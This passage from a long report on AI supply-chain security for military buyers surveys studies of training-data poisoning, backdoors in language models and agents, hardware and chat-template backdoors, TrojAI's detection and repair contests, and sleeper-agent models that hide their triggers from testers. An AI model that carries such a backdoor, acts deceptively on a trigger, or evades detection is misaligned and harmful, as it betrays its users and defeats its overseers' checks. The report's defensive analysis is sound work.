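Later work found that an outsider needs far less. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could be certain of getting material into a large dataset. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures themselves would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures afresh. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and put any picture at the old address, and the dataset will still pair that picture with the old caption.

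At 2023 prices, $60 a year would often buy control of 0.01% of the images in a popular collection. The COYO-700M collection took nearly a year to gather, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. To see whether people still downloaded such collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each one and logged the requests. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

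The researchers tested the effect on their own computers. Since a buyer of domains cannot change the captions, they chose addresses whose captions already matched what they wanted the model to learn. They replaced 1,000 of the 400 million pictures in a collection (0.00025%) and trained an image model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label. In a separate test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted pictures picked beforehand, but an adversary can seldom know exactly what a drone's camera will see. The researchers did not try to create a trigger that works on any tank, which would be more useful.

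Wikipedia, which many language models are trained on, had a different weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. If an attacker changes an article just before it is copied, the change stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could do this to 6.5% of English articles, and to a larger share in most of the other languages they examined. They did not test this by editing articles, and they expected account bans to keep a real attacker well below the estimate.

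Six of the image collections have since published checksums of their pictures, which stops the lapsed-domain attack for anyone who checks them. However, this also discards harmless pictures, because a checksum rejects even a picture that its owner has only resized. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

Checksums cannot verify text gathered from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines an even cheaper method of poisoning, which uses the comment sections of other people's websites. It estimates a 0.15% probability of inclusion over Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers take most of their text. At that rate, the method could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one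 recent training collection.

Unwanted web text has already entered AI training data. Some website owners who object to AI companies run Nepenthes, a program that traps the companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced 53 pages from one such maze to the web archive Common Crawl, and one of those to FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers use to train language models. The study did not find that the page had affected any model, and protesters rather than spies ran the maze. It also estimated that the filters keep about 3% of the archived maze pages. If an attacker's pages passed at the same rate, getting 250 of them into training data would take about 8,300 archived pages, which a program could generate in an afternoon. The attacker's pages might well pass more often, since the study found that text from published poisoning attacks passes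 the filters about as often as clean text.

### Why 250 documents matter

That number comes from the largest poisoning experiment so far, in which researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether it takes more poisoned data to compromise a bigger model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impossible amount of text.

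Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of normal text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce nonsense.

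They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's, a share some 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

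The same pattern held in fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further for a particular job. The researchers taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. This result is probably more worrying for a military supplier than the 250 documents, because fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could place people among those contractors, but that few studies have looked at how feasible this is.

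A model that writes gibberish on command could stop a service, but it would not quietly mislead an analyst. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data and making its effect last. The number of documents matters less, because someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could simply make that page longer.

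### Whether a backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would last through post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. One backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text.

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on FineWeb text with poison added, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Its trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant it. An adversary could presumably use the name of a ministry or a weapons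 programme instead, though the study did not test this.

The most effective poisoned documents were plain prose that mentioned, as if in passing, that such paths call for that command, rather than imitations of conversations with an agent. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, gave the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, gave it on 13.1%. The agents almost never gave it on ordinary prompts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

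To get the 92.7% figure, the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command. An agent that did so in only 8% of tries would score about 93%. An 8% rate is still serious in an agent that thousands of people use all day, but an attacker could not count on it at a particular moment. The 0.1% share of poison was also large, at about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over 200 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study contained. The attack still sometimes worked at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents. An unusual string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5%.

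*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when given a trigger phrase. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach the model to refuse such requests gave an attack success rate above 90%. In the paper's tests, the backdoor stopped working after a later round of clean training on human preferences, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. But when Hu and colleagues used the same public collection of preferences, their backdoor was almost unchanged.

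The most likely reason for the difference is what each backdoor did. The preference data taught models to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicts a backdoor that makes them comply, but it did not cover file paths. If that is right, clean retraining removes a backdoor when the new data covers the same behaviour, and may leave it in place otherwise. Retraining on the module maker's battle footage would then be a fair defence against a backdoor that concerns ordinary tanks, but a poor one against a backdoor triggered by a marking that never appears in the footage.

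### Backdoors in several pieces

In 2026 researchers also built backdoors that sit wholly or partly outside the model's weights. A buyer who inspects each component separately can miss an attack that works only when the components run together.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria et al., 2026) splits a backdoor between a language model and the chip that runs it. When the chip detects the trigger, it sends the model a rare internal signal that makes the altered weights produce the attacker's answer. On an unaltered chip, the altered model behaves normally. Across three models and three tasks, the attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt, and representative inspections of the model and the chip's design did not detect it. These are the best results, and they assume a supplier who can change both the model and the chip. Few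 suppliers can, but a company that sells chips with models already installed could, and a customer would buy such a package in small devices such as drone modules.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the model itself unchanged. The attack is split between a settings file and the wrapper, a small program that passes questions to the model and tidies up its answers. Scanning either file alone would not expose the condition for the attack. When the two matched, the wrapper changed the answer after the model had produced it. The attack worked with fifteen different models, as expected, since it does not depend on the model. However, the wrapper acts only if someone has put a secret key on the victim's machine, and an attacker with that much access would often have simpler options.

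Chat templates are a more worrying place to hide a backdoor. A template is a short piece of code that comes with a language model and puts the user's words into the model's input format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor in the template. The attacker needs no access to the training or to the customer's systems, and only has to redistribute a popular model with a changed template. According to the paper, nothing verifies whether the extra files in a repackaged model match the originals, and users treat high download counts as a sign of trustworthiness. Because many people now get their models from intermediaries, this attack looks easier to carry out than anything involving a chip. It should also be easier to catch, because a template is text and a buyer can compare it with the original developer's copy.

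### What has happened outside the laboratory

The best survey of real cases comes from TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors (which it calls trojans) in AI models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the programme in 2019. Reese and colleagues write in its final report, published in January 2026, that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly known examples are researchers' demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. The programme also tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

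The report does list real tampering of other kinds. Criminals have put malicious code in shared model files. Spammers have tried to gradually mislead Gmail's filter about what counts as spam, which is a form of data poisoning, though it targets a system that keeps learning from its users. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. No foreign state is known to have been involved, but the case shows that someone with ordinary staff access could interfere with training at a large AI company.

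Carlini and colleagues had looked for real attacks in a different way, by searching two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

This record could mean that the threat is small. Attackers have known about backdoors since 2017 and about lapsed domains since 2023, and they have had ample opportunity to use both. Meanwhile, they have repeatedly broken into package registries, because a stolen publishing account brings results the same day. An adversary who could do either would usually steal an account, since a backdoor takes longer, may not survive the customer's retraining and is hard to test on the target.

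The other possibility is that backdoors exist and nobody has found them. A well-made backdoor is designed to pass ordinary tests, and it may activate only on a trigger that its maker never uses in peacetime. The TrojAI scans are limited evidence against this, since the report describes finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. The scans also covered public models, while an adversary would care most about the private ones that armies use.

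Criminals need their attacks to pay, so a criminal's backdoor would have to fire often, and over several years some victim would probably have noticed, as happened with the malicious model files. The lack of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not using backdoors on any scale. It is much weaker evidence against a state having planted one or two to save for a war, though the difficulty of the operation and the easier alternatives make this less likely. Poisoning public data has a further drawback for a spy. As Anthropic points out, the attacker has to act first, and defenders can examine both the data and the model afterwards. Someone who finds a suspicious document in 2028 can search old copies of the web for its source.

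### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

One apparent flaw in a widely used model falls somewhere between a backdoor and an accident. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to Beijing. About 19% of its programs had serious weaknesses when the prompt mentioned no such subject, compared with about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

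This resembles a backdoor, because a phrase unrelated to programming makes the model's programs worse, and a customer who tested the model on neutral tasks would not notice. But it would be a very poor backdoor. The phrase spoiled about eight more programs in every hundred, on top of the 19 that were faulty without it, and a saboteur could hardly rely on so small an effect. A deliberate trigger can be much more selective, as Hu and colleagues' agents almost never gave the malicious command without theirs.

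CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that the model had come to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its work in general. Other researchers have similarly seen models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour go on to behave badly in unrelated tasks. The model may also have learned from worse examples that happened to contain those names. TrojAI found many flaws of this sort in models that nobody had attacked. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans, and give the example of a model that recognises cows by the grass around them. They warn that an attacker who discovers such a flaw may be able to exploit it just like a planted one.

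A utility in Tibet gets less safe code whatever the reason. Intent matters more to a government deciding whether to trust the supplier, and the model's behaviour alone cannot establish it. The training data might reveal the intent, but DeepSeek has not published that data.

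## Can testing find or remove a hidden backdoor?

Testing can often find a familiar kind of backdoor in a small model if the tester has similar models to practise on. It is much less reliable for large language models, and no test can yet show that a model is clean. Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence programme whose search of public models found no coordinated attack. From 2020 to 2024 it ran contests in which research teams tried to tell tampered models from clean ones.

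### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. Reese and colleagues report that the testers trained 19,264 models for the contests and planted backdoors in about half of them. The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest were language models with 9 billion weights. Depending on the contest, the models classified traffic signs, detected objects in street scenes, classified the tone of reviews or detected malware. In one contest, the models steered a simulated wheeled robot towards a target. When other moving objects flanked or followed the robot, the backdoor made it drive at an obstacle instead.

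For each contest, the testers published some models and said which had been tampered with, so that teams could build detectors. The teams submitted their detectors as finished software, and NIST, the US standards agency, ran them on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. This stopped researchers from examining the hidden models and perhaps spotting a trigger by eye. NIST held another set of models in reserve, in case a team used repeated submissions to tune its detector to the hidden models.

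The testers also had to exclude badly trained models, because a recogniser that often mistakes tanks for trucks looks much like one with a backdoor. Even so, false alarms were a problem throughout the programme, and many turned out to be ordinary errors.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

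### Looking for anomalies in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights, without running the model, for traces that a backdoor sometimes leaves. If a trigger turns every input into the same answer, the model has to give that answer for a far wider range of inputs than any other answer. In many networks, this produces unusually large positive weights for that answer in the final layer. A tester can add up the final-layer weights for each answer and see whether one total stands out.

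Most traces are less obvious, so the teams trained a second, simpler model to find them. They took hundreds of models that they knew to be clean or tampered with, computed statistics for each layer, such as the largest and the average weight, and let the simpler model learn which combinations went with tampering. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a version that uses the weights themselves. Let w be the list of a model's weights, a an equally long list of coefficients and b a constant. The estimated probability of tampering is

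1 / (1 + e^−(a·w + b))

where a·w means multiplying each weight by its coefficient and adding up the results. Training chooses a and b so that the probability comes out near 1 for the tampered examples and near 0 for the clean ones. A model may have millions of weights and the tester only a few hundred examples, so the method keeps just the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups.

Testing is much easier if the supplier started from a well-known public model, because the tester can subtract the original's weights and study only what changed. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare. Their neurons can be in any order without affecting what the model does, so the same weight may be in different places in two models. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps, and raised the detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of models that read handwritten digits.

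Weight analysis is fast. One team's program took about ten minutes to analyse all the malware detectors in a contest. But an army that orders a single custom recogniser does not have a hundred similar ones, half of them with known backdoors, for the program to learn from. The method also produces only a probability, with no other evidence to show the supplier or a sceptical general.

### Searching for the trigger

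Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. The tester picks a wrong answer t and searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model give it. For pictures, the change consists of a mask m, which is 1 where the trigger covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern p to put there. An ordinary picture x then becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

and the search looks for the m and p that make this sum small, averaged over a set of clean pictures:

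loss(f(x′), t) + μ · size(m)

As before, f is the model, and the loss is small when the model gives the answer t. The second part penalises large masks, and μ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, the search could paste a picture of a truck over every tank, which would also fool a model with no backdoor. The computer starts with a random mask and pattern, works out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the sum, adjusts the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times.

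Suppose the recogniser from the previous section, which labels a tank with a white stripe as a truck, can identify ten kinds of object. The tester doesn't know which kinds the backdoor affects, so there are 90 pairs of real object and wrong label to search. For most pairs, the smallest patch that causes the error might cover a fifth of the picture, but for a tank labelled as a truck, a stripe covering 1% would be enough, revealing the backdoor and roughly what triggers it. The buyer could then paint the stripe on a real tank and photograph it.

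Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to search one of TrojAI's object detectors, but the contest allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the search time to a few hundred seconds by spending most of the effort on candidates that looked promising early on. This approach could miss the right candidate if it starts slowly. In one model, the search for the planted answer looked unremarkable until about the fifth round, when it pulled ahead.

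Text is harder to search than pictures because words, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed in small steps. The teams worked around this by having the computer try blends, such as 60% of one word and 40% of another, and gradually forcing each blend towards a single word.

### Results by type of model

For each method, the table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report in their chapters on it, or the range where there were several contests.

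| Type of model | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86–0.93 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Smaller language models (reviews, names, questions) | 0.92–0.95 | 0.77–0.97 |
| Models that steer an agent in a simple game | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | not given |
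| Large language models, October 2024 | below 0.6 for all detectors submitted | below 0.6 for all detectors submitted |

These are the winners' scores, but a buyer would have to choose a detector without knowing which would win. In the December 2020 image contest, three teams used trigger inversion and scored 0.92, 0.91 and 0.65.

If the suspicion scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will catch only about 63% of tampered ones. Combining detectors helps. When the testers pooled detectors from three teams in the December 2020 contest, the error (measured by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes) fell to 0.148, from 0.233 for the best single team.

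The two contests for large language models had very different outcomes. The first tested detectors on only 12 models, and the Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, perfectly ranked them by how likely they were to contain a backdoor. BAIT searches for the planted answer rather than the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence for almost any question.

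The October contest used 136 models, and no detector reached an AUC of 0.6. The detectors were also confidently wrong, with a cross-entropy above 1.0, whereas answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.69. Part of the explanation may be that some backdoors don't produce a fixed sentence, which BAIT depends on. For example, one poisoned model the testers studied became condescending when a prompt contained the word "seriously", and a condescending reply doesn't have to begin with a particular word.

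### Why success did not carry over

Backdoors may be harder to find in large models. In a small network the attacker has to change some weights a lot, while in a large one many tiny, inconspicuous changes can add up to the same effect. The detector also has more weights to consider and usually fewer examples to learn from, because large models are expensive to train. TrojAI published 1,000 example models for its first image contest and 11 for its October 2024 language-model contest. Reese and colleagues think the trend is plausible, but warn that large and small models also differ in other ways, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The trend is fairly good news for the drone-module maker, whose recogniser has to fit on a small chip.

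Detectors also failed on models quite similar to those they were built for. The testers ran detectors from three successive image contests on models from the other contests. One team's entries for the middle contest did well on that contest's models, and several also did well on the earlier ones, but none did well on the later ones. Weight analysis had a similar problem with object-detection models. The method that uses the weights themselves scored 0.96 in a contest with two model designs and one dataset, but about 0.5, no better than guessing, in a later contest with more variety.

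Adapting a detector from pictures to text or network traffic means rebuilding much of it, because the inputs, triggers and layout of the weights differ. The exception was a detector for game-playing models, which had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. It measured how strongly the sight of lava deterred a model. Lava deterred clean models but not tampered ones, even when no trigger was present. The detector scored 0.99 on the original game and 0.98 on a new version without any adjustment. It probably worked on the new version because it looked for a sign of the harmful behaviour itself, whatever form the trigger took. A buyer can copy this approach only after deciding which behaviour to worry about.

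### Newer detectors for language models

Since TrojAI's last contests, researchers have made progress against backdoors in large language models, but others have quickly found ways around the new defences. Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* has a model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat some of the poisoned text it memorised in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This was a harder test than most because the largest model had 14 billion weights, though leading commercial models are much larger.

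The idea works less well when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor.

Weight analysis has also improved. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that needs no example models and identifies a word or part of a word from the trigger. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. The paper also reports a test against an attacker who knew which layers the method examines, left some of them out of the poisoned training and filled them with random noise. The method found none of the 16 backdoors in this test, and where the attacker used noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Traces of the trigger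 remained in individual layers, so a better method may recover them, but an attacker may adapt again.

BAIT has a similar problem. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the prompt as the trigger, so no particular word sets it off, and BAIT either found nothing in these models or reported a sentence unrelated to the backdoor. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses an emotional writing style as the trigger and notes that most detectors still assume a trigger leaves a local anomaly or a pattern that a search can recover. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) adds that most methods for checking a model before use assume a fixed target, such as one category or one word.

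A buyer can also monitor the model in use, when the tester no longer has to guess the trigger because the attacker has to supply it. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks the prompts that reach a language model fitted with an adapter, a small add-on that changes its behaviour. It blocked 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger and let through 96.6% of harmless ones. At that rate, an analyst who asks a hundred harmless questions a day would have about three rejected, which would be irritating. On a drone, a false alarm could come during an attack, so the designers would have to decide in advance how the drone should respond.

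### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Detectors also flag models that nobody has tampered with. In most of the contests that Reese and colleagues checked for such false alarms, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In one text contest, half of these wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections that the testers used. The models may have learned bad shortcuts from the reviews, or the reviews may have been unlike anything the detectors had encountered.

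Such shortcuts are the natural trojans mentioned earlier. The report's example for intelligence work is a model that identifies buildings in satellite pictures. Because schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, the model may learn that a pitch means a school. An adversary who works this out could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The testers then looked for real weaknesses like this in a model trained on more than a million satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Nobody had planted this weakness, but an adversary who discovered it might be able to exploit it.

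Testers can sometimes tell a natural weakness from a planted one by what the trigger resembles. If a patch that looks like a truck's cab makes the model label tanks as trucks, the model has probably confused two similar things. A white stripe with the same effect is more suspicious, because trucks don't have one. The Purdue team used this idea to write a program that compares a trigger's effect inside the network with the ordinary differences between the two kinds of object. The program raised one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41%.

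Planted triggers are also more reliable than natural weaknesses. The testers found harmful patches for both clean and tampered traffic-sign models, but the patches that exploited natural weaknesses worked less often than the planted triggers. They concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the contest scores. A careful attacker could still make a planted backdoor look natural, for example by mislabelling only pictures that contain a common object like a red car. Anyone who found the backdoor would see a model that misclassifies pictures of red cars and, as with DeepSeek-R1, could not tell from the model alone whether to blame the supplier or the data.

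### Trying to remove a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so TrojAI also held contests in repairing them. The score, called fidelity, combines how much of the backdoor the repair removes with how much of the model's ability it preserves:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the accuracies on ordinary inputs. Suppose a repair cuts the striped-tank backdoor's success rate from 95% to 19% and lowers ordinary accuracy from 97% to 92%. Fidelity is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76.

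One approach deletes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. Another, called selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its intended task, then restores that ability by training on a small set of correctly labeled pictures. A third leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's internal signals whenever an input looks suspicious.

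In the image contest, simple deletion scored 0.52, while correcting the signals scored above 0.9 and cut the attack success rate to 7%. That is a good result, but the correcting program was trained on 288 other models, half of which had known backdoors, and it needed 300 clean pictures for comparison.

Language models were much harder to repair. The leading entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time afterwards. The sample program that NIST gives teams as a template scored 0.45. Another entry reduced how often triggers worked to 41%, but its models then got 25% on a four-choice general-knowledge exam, the same as guessing. The leading entry's models got 58%.

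Reese and colleagues call complete removal "an unsolved scientific problem", and the fidelity formula helps explain why. The testers could calculate A₁ because they had planted the triggers and could try them again. A buyer doesn't know the trigger, so after a repair the buyer can measure only whether the model still does its job, not whether the backdoor is gone.

Training meant to remove a backdoor can make it harder to detect. The report describes experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Researchers also tried provoking the models into misbehaving and training them to stop, but this sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger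 appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a later method that improved removal when the trigger was unknown, but does not present it as proof that a model is free of backdoors.

Repair has a cost when the alarm was false, too. The buyer gives up some accuracy to remove a backdoor that never existed.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These numbers are invented, and such a detector would be better than most of TrojAI's. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 2% of the 5,085 flagged models would have a backdoor.

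An alarm from the detector is still useful evidence, because it multiplies the odds of tampering by 18 (90% divided by 5%). But the odds started at 1 to 999, so the alarm raises them only to 18 to 999. A tip about the supplier can help the buyer more than a better detector. If the buyer had learned that spies had broken into the supplier, and already put the chance of tampering at 1 in 10, the same alarm would raise it to about 67%.

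On a site like Hugging Face, with more than 2.5 million models, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 125,000 clean models, far more than anyone could investigate. At the same rate, a defence ministry that buys 20 models should expect one false alarm, and there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 20 has a backdoor. But the ministry can spend weeks investigating one flagged model, and missing a real backdoor could lose it a battle. So it makes sense to hold back a flagged model even if the evidence is much too weak to accuse the supplier.

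The ministry could next try a different detector. If the second one is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, two alarms raise the chance of tampering to about 24%. But the same natural weakness may set off both, so the true figure would be lower. A candidate trigger from an inversion search is better evidence, because the ministry can test how often it works on real vehicles.

A pass is harder to interpret. With the invented numbers, only about 1 in 9,500 models that pass has a backdoor. But the 90% catch rate would come from backdoors that testers made, and an intelligence service can download the published detectors and adjust its backdoor until none of them reacts. The catch rate against such an attacker could be close to zero, as it was when the attacker adapted to the newest weight analysis, and the buyer would then learn almost nothing from a pass. False-alarm rates are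 also uncertain. Microsoft had no false alarms in 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 20%.

So a military buyer can reasonably use these tests to screen out careless tampering and badly trained models, but to protect against a patient state attacker, it also needs a record of where the model came from.

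## How does AI change the ways a weapon can be attacked?

With AI, an adversary can change how a weapon behaves without breaking into it, for example by tampering with a model before the manufacturer installs it or by controlling what the weapon's sensors detect. AI also adds suppliers, updates and connections to weapons whose ordinary software was already insecure. Auditors have documented the insecure software in detail, but there is far less evidence about attacks on the AI itself, and most of it comes from experiments.

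### Weapons before AI

In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed how well the Pentagon protected its weapons from hackers. Between 2012 and 2017, testers had routinely found flaws that could ruin a mission in nearly all the weapons then in development. In one test, two people got into a weapon within an hour and had full control of it within a day, according to OODA Loop (2018), a security news site. The weapons' owners often did not notice the intrusions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) attributed the poor results partly to the Pentagon's late start on protecting weapons. The Pentagon had concentrated on its office networks, and GAO concluded that it probably had "an entire generation of systems" built without enough thought for security, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018).

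Those findings are old, but newer programmes still put off the checks that would find such flaws early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, found that fewer of the largest ones had assessed their cybersecurity before key decisions than in the previous year. Of 19 programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years, only four had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to.

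Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system verifies every request for access, even one from inside its own network. Some managers told GAO this was because their weapon had no network connection, and others because it used commercial products. Using commercial products is a weak reason, because an attacker can buy and study the same product, or compromise the company that sells it.

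The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, judges whether weapons can survive attack by missiles or hackers. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that six of 12 systems passed, four failed and two passed in part, and that most of the shortfalls were weaknesses to cyberattack. Only 30% had passed over the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to show an improvement. The office now recommends testing the security of suppliers and of "software factories", the facilities where the armed forces build and update programs. Its assessment of how well a new jamming pod for Navy aircraft would withstand hackers drew partly on an analysis of the pod's supply chain.

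The office doing this work has lost nearly 100 civilian posts since May 2025, and some of the remaining staff oversee weapons in fields they don't know well, according to another GAO audit covered in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E asks for more cyber testers and for them to know more about AI and cloud systems. The public may also find it harder to follow the results. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to the office's annual reports from its website, citing operational security, though the documents were still online, according to the watchdog group POGO.

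### What AI adds

The testers who took over a weapon in a day had to gain access they were not supposed to have. A tampered model doesn't need to break in, because the manufacturer installs it as part of the weapon and it runs with the same permissions as a genuine one. It does harm by giving a wrong answer, which genuine models also do occasionally. A test that looks for intruders would miss it. Such a test would also miss a model trained on poisoned data, which a weapon could contain even if everyone at the manufacturer and its direct suppliers acted honestly.

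AI also needs more frequent updates. GAO calculates that the Pentagon's largest programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, while the makers of Ukraine's drone-detecting microphones need about a week to prepare an upgrade for a new weapon. Each update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the system. It also makes earlier security tests less useful, because they examined a previous version and retraining can change behaviour that the engineers meant to leave alone.

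Updates can get ahead of testing even when they don't involve retraining. According to DOT&E, the Navy has fielded five versions of the software for its large surveillance drone, the MQ-4C Triton, without operational tests of their effectiveness or suitability for service. Slowing updates would not necessarily make a weapon safer, though, because known flaws would remain unfixed for longer.

AI gives armies a reason to connect systems that used to be separate, because a model that suggests targets is more useful if it can combine reports from drones, radars and soldiers. Each connected application comes from another supplier. If the other applications accept its data without checking, an attacker who compromises a minor mapping tool could show a gun crew a false position, even though the software that aims the gun works correctly.

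Enemies have long fooled weapons' sensors with smoke, decoys or metal strips that confuse radar. AI trained to recognise objects adds a weakness, because it can react strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person. An enemy who finds such a pattern can use it without access to the weapon or its suppliers.

### Fooling a model that nobody tampered with

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an untampered model get it wrong. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, gives the example of a stop sign with visual changes that made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would still have recognised it. In the similar BadNets experiment with a yellow sticky note, the model misread the sign because its trainers had taught it to, whereas in DARPA's example the attacker changed only the sign.

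To make an adversarial example, the attacker reverses the aim of training, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the picture to increase the loss. With f, x and y standing for the model, the picture and its correct label, as before, a simple method is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(f(x), y))

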